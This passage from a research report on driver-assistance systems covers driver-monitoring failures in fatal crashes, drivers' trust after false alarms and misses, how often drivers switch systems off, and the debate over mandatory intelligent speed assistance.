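Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed the weaknesses of this design. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise active hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph and killed its driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs where the Ford's driver looked in the last five seconds:

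| Looking at | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second of the five, in three glances that were each too short to recognise a stopped car. But a glance of 0.2 seconds is enough to reset Ford's five-second timer. The monitoring software wrongly classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

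Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings reward stricter monitoring, also counts shorter glances. A car has to detect when the driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and the count resets only if the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a car that met this rule should have detected the distraction. It is less certain that another alert would have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact.

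The driver may also have had the wrong expectations. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control is designed not to brake for a stationary vehicle unless it has already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual doesn't mention the restriction. Moments before the crash, the car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda, much as the leading car did on Volvo's test track.

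In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a still image showed a rectangular object in one hand at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated the pose with a phone in a similar car. When their test driver looked straight at the phone, the software classified the driver as looking at the road. The agency considers phone use likely but not certain. Alcohol had also impaired the Philadelphia driver, who was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so distraction was only part of the cause.

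Good test results don't rule out such weaknesses. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all its requirements for driver monitoring. Ford's systems came very close, and they immediately issued an alert when something covered the camera or the driver's face.

The clearest evidence that drivers learn to satisfy an attention monitor comes from a study of older technology, in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. At that time the car checked attention only through a force sensor in the steering wheel. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the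 wheel in time. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder.

A camera check is harder to pass without looking up, but there are hints that drivers adapt to it in the same way. Nkusi and colleagues tested a simulated system whose camera monitoring applied both the UN's five-second limit and Euro NCAP's cumulative one. Drivers had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time in each of the five drives. But their individual glances away tended to get longer until the fourth drive, especially among drivers who had never received a takeover request, though the researchers did not test this trend statistically. They conclude that this kind of monitoring may not be enough to keep city driving safe.

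The most favourable evidence comes from a study published by VDA, the German car industry's association. It concludes that drivers with hands-free Level 2 systems watch the road at least as well as those who have to hold the wheel, and take no longer to intervene, provided that a camera monitors their gaze. This is a good argument for cameras over steering sensors, and Victor and colleagues' results support it as far as gaze is concerned. Their reminders raised the share of time drivers spent looking at the road shortly before the hazard from 76% to 93%. However, more than a quarter of the drivers who got reminders still failed to avoid the hazard. A camera can't directly detect that a driver who is watching the road is waiting for the car to act.

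The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warnings must also work during manual driving.

### Asleep with the system on

Several incidents in 2026 involved drivers who may have been asleep. Just before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends, the 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, though the car's data could show whether it was. The California Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version. If the driver's account is right, the car failed to stop for the closure and its monitoring failed to wake him in time.

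In July, someone filmed a driver who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. The driver wore large sunglasses, and Tesla's manual warns that its camera monitoring does not activate if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes, the light is poor, or something covers the camera. Digital Trends also reports that a US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers, and that some owners have fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

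These cases show that people can sleep, or at least appear to, in a moving car that is supposed to prevent it. They don't show how common this is, because people film and share the striking cases and nobody has counted the trips on which the driver stayed awake. Not all inattentive drivers are ignoring what they have heard from the company. When someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he said they could, depending on the traffic around them. Texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state.

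### What a correction costs in glances

Drivers who do catch an error may have to look away from the road to correct it. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend that no single glance away should last more than two seconds. Euro NCAP requires an alert after three seconds, and the UN rules for Level 2 systems require one after five. The table sets these limits beside some measured times, with the distance a car covers at 80 km/h:

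| Time looking away | Seconds | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average glance during a hands-free phone call | 0.6 | 13 m |
| Longest glance at the screen in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash | 1.6 | 36 m |
| NHTSA's recommended maximum | 2 | 44 m |
| Euro NCAP's limit for one glance | 3 | 67 m |
| Choosing a sign on a touchscreen, if done in one look | 4.0 | 89 m |
| UN limit for one glance | 5 | 111 m |

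The four seconds come from the 2019 simulator study in which most participants labelled signs while barely looking at the road. In a car that needs supervision, a sensible driver would split the task into two or three glances, which could each stay under two seconds and together fall well within Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in 30. The driver would also have to look at the road between glances for long enough to see what is there. Short glances at the screen are not enough on their own, since each of the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen in the last five seconds was also under two seconds.

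Speaking requires less looking away from the road. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) measured drivers' glances during five tasks, including a hands-free call and conversations with Google's voice assistant, Gemini Live. During the call, glances away from the road averaged 0.6 seconds and glances at the road 9.8 seconds, so drivers looked away about 6% of the time. In all five tasks, glances at the road were much longer than glances away. A spoken correction such as "that sign is for the side road" should take the driver's eyes off the road about as little, provided that the driver doesn't have to look for a microphone button first. Speaking still takes mental effort, which glance times don't measure.

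Drivers can find pedals and familiar steering wheel buttons by touch, without looking. But not every button on the wheel is a good way to relabel something, as the mistakes with the one in the Japanese pedestrian study showed.

The timing of a correction matters as much as its length. A car could wait until it has stopped before asking about a takeover, instead of asking straight afterwards as Tesla's cars did.

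False warnings draw drivers' eyes from the road without correcting anything. About half of the 3,858 Autopilot reminders in the IIHS study went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register, or about one unnecessary reminder every six miles. Each reminder appeared on the central display as an icon with a written message, so a driver who wanted to read it had to look away from the road.

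At the junction, an intelligent speed assistance system that has accepted the false 50 limit would sound an alarm even though the driver is doing a legal 80. The driver would probably glance at the dashboard to find out why, then look for a sign that is already behind the car. After enough mornings of false alarms, the driver may stop checking, and will then also miss the correct warning when the limit really is 50.

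Designers could at least use warnings to direct the driver's eyes. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* argues that making drivers aware of a hazard may not be enough, and that a warning may have to guide their attention to a particular place. A soft tone from the right when the camera picks up a sign on the right would draw the driver's eyes to the side road while the sign is still in view.

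## Trust after errors and corrections

A driver whose car gives a false speed warning at the same junction every morning may soon decide that speed warnings are worthless everywhere. It would be more useful to conclude only that the display is unreliable at that junction. A driver who has never noticed an error may decide that the warnings are always right.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a driver relies on a system and how reliable it is. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains two ways it can fail. A driver who trusts the system too much leaves its errors uncorrected, while one who trusts it too little ignores a useful function or turns it off.

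The same speed warning can lead some drivers to rely on it too much and others to turn it off. Some of the 60 Australian drivers whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed rarely looked at the speedometer any more because they expected an alarm if they went too fast. If their car mistook a 50 zone for a 70 zone, they would speed through it without an alarm. Another driver had turned the warning off because the beeping was annoying, and so would also miss correct warnings.

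One overall level of trust can't be right for a system that works well in some places and badly in others. Suppose the displayed limit is correct 99% of the time on motorways but only 60% of the time where side roads have their own signs. A driver who expects it to be correct 90% of the time trusts it too little on the motorway and too much near the side roads. One of the Australian drivers had seen adaptive cruise control stop the car at traffic lights, but it had been stopping for the vehicle in front. At a later red light there was no vehicle in front, so the car kept going and the driver had to brake hard.

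### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that doesn't exist, and a miss is a failure to warn about a real one. According to earlier work reviewed in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020), people who have had false alarms respond later to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call lower compliance. After misses, people watch more closely and take over without being asked, which is called lower reliance.

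Researchers used to think that false alarms harmed trust more than misses did, because false alarms are more noticeable and demand an unnecessary response. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of the older experiments used difficult detection tasks. Their results may not apply when people can see for themselves what the system has missed, as a driver usually can with a stopped car.

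Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested how a system's errors affect trust with 80 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants searched for targets on a screen while the car drove, and each drive included 12 events. The system missed four obstacles for one group, gave four false alarms to another, made two of each error for a third, and made no errors for the fourth. Trust at the end was lower after the misses than after the false alarms (p < 0.001).

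Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, varied the number of errors as well. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 each made six simulated drives of 15 events and rated their trust after every event. On each drive the system made one, three or six errors, which were all misses or all false alarms. With three or six errors, trust was lower after misses than after false alarms. Trust recovered a little when the system got later events right, but never reached the level of the drives with one error.

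The same experiment shows that drivers can be slow to take over when a nearly perfect system fails. When the system made only one error and drivers were busy with a tablet, they took over after an average of 6.1 seconds if the system missed, compared with 4.5 seconds if it gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in those extra 1.6 seconds. Some delay is inevitable without a warning, but across all the drives the extra delay averaged only 0.65 seconds.

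Drivers also took 0.41 seconds longer to take over at the event after a miss. This is surprising, because a driver who has just seen the system miss something should be watching more closely. Chen and Liu report that participants remained sceptical of the alerts after several errors, so they may have checked the road before acting on the next alert. After a false alarm, the change in takeover time was small and not significant.

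*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) also found that missing collision warnings reduced trust more than false ones, although false alarms made drivers slower to brake. Li and colleagues had 30 people decide whether a simulated car should brake at a foggy junction, and trust was again lower in the miss events than in the false-alarm events. But the miss events all had a pedestrian about to cross, even for the group whose system never made an error, so part of the difference may come from the pedestrian.

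For speed limits, the order could well be reversed, with false alarms reducing trust more than misses. The false 50 at the junction produces a false alarm, and a falsely high limit produces a miss. In the simulators, participants found out about a miss when an obstacle appeared in front of them, but a driver may never notice a falsely high limit. An unnoticed error can't reduce trust, so such misses would leave drivers trusting ISA more than they should. No experiment has tested this directly, but it fits drivers' complaints.

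In a thesis, Kass reports that about half of the forward-collision alarms in recordings of everyday driving were unnecessary, so a driver who ignored every alarm would be right about half of the time. The software had worked as designed when it gave the unnecessary alarms, but drivers responded to them little or not at all.

### Who turns the systems off

Thatcham Research tested three cars and found that even the best got about one speed limit change in ten wrong. Its chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, believes such errors lead drivers to give up on ISA: "It frustrates and distracts them, and they turn it off" (Doyle, 2026, *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*). This is plausible, but Thatcham measured the errors, not how many drivers turn the system off.

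Which?'s *'Dangerous', 'annoying' and 'absolutely hopeless'* reports on hundreds of emails sent in response to a call for feedback, most of them damning. One man had rented a Cupra abroad and was driving at 110 km/h on a motorway when the car braked to 40 km/h because, he said, it had detected a sign on a side road. Another drove 40 miles on the M1 while his MG displayed the 40 mph limit from roadworks he had already passed. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, so the emails show what can go wrong and how it feels, but not how often it happens.

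The representative Which? survey gives a less dramatic picture, with 54% of drivers turning off at least one of five functions at least some of the time. Speed assistance came first, as described earlier, followed by lane-keeping (42%), emergency braking (34%), attention monitoring (32%) and blind-spot monitoring (30%). Half of those who turned off lane-keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Drivers mostly found speed assistance unnecessary, by contrast, so better accuracy alone may not persuade them to keep it on.

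Surveys depend on what drivers remember and admit. For actual settings, the best source is Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. In 2023, observers checked cars that owners had brought in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. They recorded only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts:

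| System | Cars checked | Switched on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% |

At least one Mazda model left the factory with its speed warning off, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the audible version on. Many owners may never have heard the sound, so the 14% doesn't mean that the other 86% of drivers had rejected it.

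No comparable measurement seems to be public for the mandatory European systems, although manufacturers had to report such figures to the authorities. Researchers would need to record whether intelligent speed assistance (ISA) was on during each trip. It comes back on at every start, so checking parked cars wouldn't show whether drivers turn it off.

Lane systems show that drivers can come back to a function they once disliked. An earlier study found only 51% of them switched on, compared with 87% in a later study in the same area. Part of the rise comes from a different mix of makes, but for the four makes in both studies the rate rose or stayed high. According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), many cars now vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping, and more of them put the off switch in a menu. Cox and colleagues found that systems with the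 off switch in a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with an off button. Some of the higher use therefore comes from better design, and some from the inconvenience of switching the systems off.

Experience with a system may also make drivers more accepting of it. In *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist (ISA) Technology*, Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025) surveyed 286 California drivers recruited online and through universities. They found that 62% expected ISA to reduce their speeding, but many worried about its accuracy, their privacy and losing control. Drivers who had used ISA were far more likely to support making it mandatory, while those who hadn't mostly wanted a system that only advises. People who like the idea are more likely to choose a car that has ISA, so this doesn't prove that using it increases support.

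### Reasons to take over

Distrust is one of several reasons drivers leave assistance off. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 35 Americans who had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping together for more than six months. Some doubted the car would detect a child running into the road. Others found adaptive cruise control pointless in a city where they had to brake and resume at every block. One turned off Tesla's FSD because they worried other drivers would blame them for how it drove. Another believed the car could see more than a person can, but preferred to be cautious because any accident would be the driver's fault.

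The study counts all of this as disuse, including turning a function off for a single stretch of road. Some of it is better described as good calibration. One driver's car kept steering back towards the painted lines at roadworks where cones had moved the lane, so the driver used the indicator to disengage the steering assistance. Another took over when FSD started to drive into a construction area. Which? similarly suggests turning off the function that matches the car's speed to the limit on roads where it has been wrong before, though it advises against switching safety functions off in general.

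Perceived risk is a strong trigger for taking over. According to Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, He et al. (2022) found that drivers override partial automation when a situation feels dangerous, such as when another car cuts in close ahead. In the simulator study by Azevedo-Sa et al., participants felt more at risk on winding roads than on straight ones, and those who felt more at risk trusted the car less.

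A driver's sense of danger does not always match whether the car is making an error. A driver may brake for a car cutting in that the system had already detected, yet feel no risk when the display shows a speed limit of 50 in a 30 zone. Perceived risk therefore prompts drivers to correct missed vehicles more reliably than wrong speed limits.

According to the same summary, Nordhoff (2024) found that FSD Beta users also took over because of how they perceived the automation or other road users. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses an earlier set of 103 interviews with Autopilot and FSD Beta users, which also found that some drivers relied on the system too much and intervened late, partly because they couldn't tell how it made decisions. Some knowingly bypassed the hands-on-wheel check, and others used the system in unsafe places because they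 didn't understand its limits.

### What drivers expect after a correction

A correction could lower a driver's trust by reminding them that the car was wrong, or raise it by showing them that they can deal with the error. Researchers have hardly measured this over weeks of real driving, and the short simulator studies of relabelling don't settle the question.

The effect of a correction may depend largely on whether the driver thinks the car has learned from it, and there seems to be little research on that belief. If the driver at the junction thinks that pressing the accelerator has taught the car the right limit, but the car stores nothing, the driver may be less alert when it slows again the next morning. If the car does learn but the driver doesn't know it, an accidental press can change the car's speed on later trips for no obvious reason. The Porsche commuter was right that correcting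 the commercial system was futile. Drivers in the later trial wanted the car to show what it had learned.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore the driver's acceptance of the car before its driving improves. If a voice assistant thanks the driver for correcting a mistaken speed limit of 50 and promises to remember, the driver may feel reassured even though the sign recognition hasn't changed. The paper recommends judging these conversations by what drivers later let the car do, not only by how they feel straight afterwards. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies directly to cars that ask for a reason after every takeover.

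Many drivers start out with wrong ideas about what their car can do. Tsapi, van der Linde and colleagues (2020), in *How to maximize the road safety benefits of ADAS?*, surveyed more than 9,000 drivers in six European countries for the FIA, an international motoring federation. Most had received no training and relied on the seller, the manual or trial and error. Many trusted the systems highly but knew too little about them.

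Better displays may not correct drivers' mistaken beliefs about automated cars. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a Volvo on a public road near Gothenburg. The car had a real Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 system, in which a person hidden in the back seat did the driving. Participants were told beforehand what each system could do. They then used two displays, one of which the researchers had designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. With both displays, drivers confused the two modes, forgot necessary actions and took wrong ones. Novakazi and colleagues trace many of these errors to what people already believed about automated cars. The study was too small to show how much the clearer display helped.

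### When an explanation makes an error convincing

Showing drivers what the car has detected can improve their understanding without raising their trust, as the boxes around recognised vehicles did in the Japanese simulator study. That may be the right outcome if the system has serious weaknesses. Metz and colleagues (2025), cited by Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, similarly found that people who repeatedly drove with a prototype Level 3 system on real roads understood it better and felt safer, but didn't trust it more overall.

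Displaying the system's uncertainty has also helped drivers take over in snow. Such a display works only if it reflects what the software can detect. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) makes this point about lane-keeping, where drivers rely on an icon to tell whether the car has found the lane, although earlier research had not established whether the icon is accurate. At the junction, the camera system would probably assign very high confidence to its reading of the number 50, so showing that confidence accurately would make the false limit look more trustworthy.

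Explanations can also lead drivers to trust a system that is wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes research by Cabitza and colleagues in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believed the system without checking, even when the explanations were wrong. At the junction, a message such as "50 sign detected on the right" would be true, and it might persuade a driver who had been about to press the accelerator not to do so. The same work warns that explanations can't do much for trust if the system performs badly, which is appropriate for ISA.

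### Should inaccurate warnings be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory intelligent speed assistance (ISA) point to the harm speeding does. British police caught more than 270,000 people doing over 40 mph in 30 mph zones in 2025, according to Auto Express, and the RAC, a motoring organisation, wants every new car model in the UK to have a version of ISA that holds the speed down. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible speed warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. In *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026) found that companies that had fitted speed-limiting ISA to their vehicles largely reported less speeding. However, a company can insist on a system that a private owner would switch off.

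A mandatory warning can be worthwhile even if many drivers turn it off. As a rough calculation, suppose the benefit is proportional to the share of driving done with the warning on. A mandatory warning that drivers turn off for half of their driving would then prevent 2.5% of fatal crashes, while a voluntary one that only 14% of drivers use would prevent 0.7%. Both figures are probably too high, because the people who speed most are the most likely to turn the warning off, but the mandatory warning would still prevent more fatal crashes.

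Critics dispute the calculation's assumption that false warnings do no harm beyond making some drivers switch ISA off. Drivers who hear too many false warnings may leave it on but stop listening, in which case the share of cars with ISA on is a poor measure of safety. Drivers who turn off an annoying function may also lose others with it. Passingham notes in *Is technology ruining new cars?* that in many cars, turning off ordinary lane-keeping also turns off the emergency version. In the American data, cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on. This could mean that annoyance with one function leads drivers to turn off others, or that some people like assistance more than others do.

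The evidence so far favours keeping the mandate. Nobody has shown that false speed warnings cause more deaths than correct ones prevent, and most British drivers who switched the function off didn't give inaccuracy as their reason. But the critics have a strong case against the beeps. Euro NCAP's technical director told Passingham that the organisation hopes the EU's "unacceptable audible warnings" will be overturned. Even ETSC, which campaigns for road safety, published a University of Leeds study in which drivers found sounds and vibrating pedals annoying and preferred a car that controls the speed itself.

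That preference makes accuracy more important, because a wrongly detected limit of 50 would then slow the car instead of only making a noise. Letting drivers go further over the limit before the warning sounds is a safer way to reduce annoyance. According to Cox and colleagues, 80% of American drivers in one survey would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would at 1 or 2 mph over. They suggest setting the threshold as a percentage, perhaps 11% over the limit, which would still protect pedestrians on slow streets. This would spare drivers many correct warnings about minor speeding, but it would not prevent the false alarm at the junction, where the car is far above the limit it has wrongly detected.
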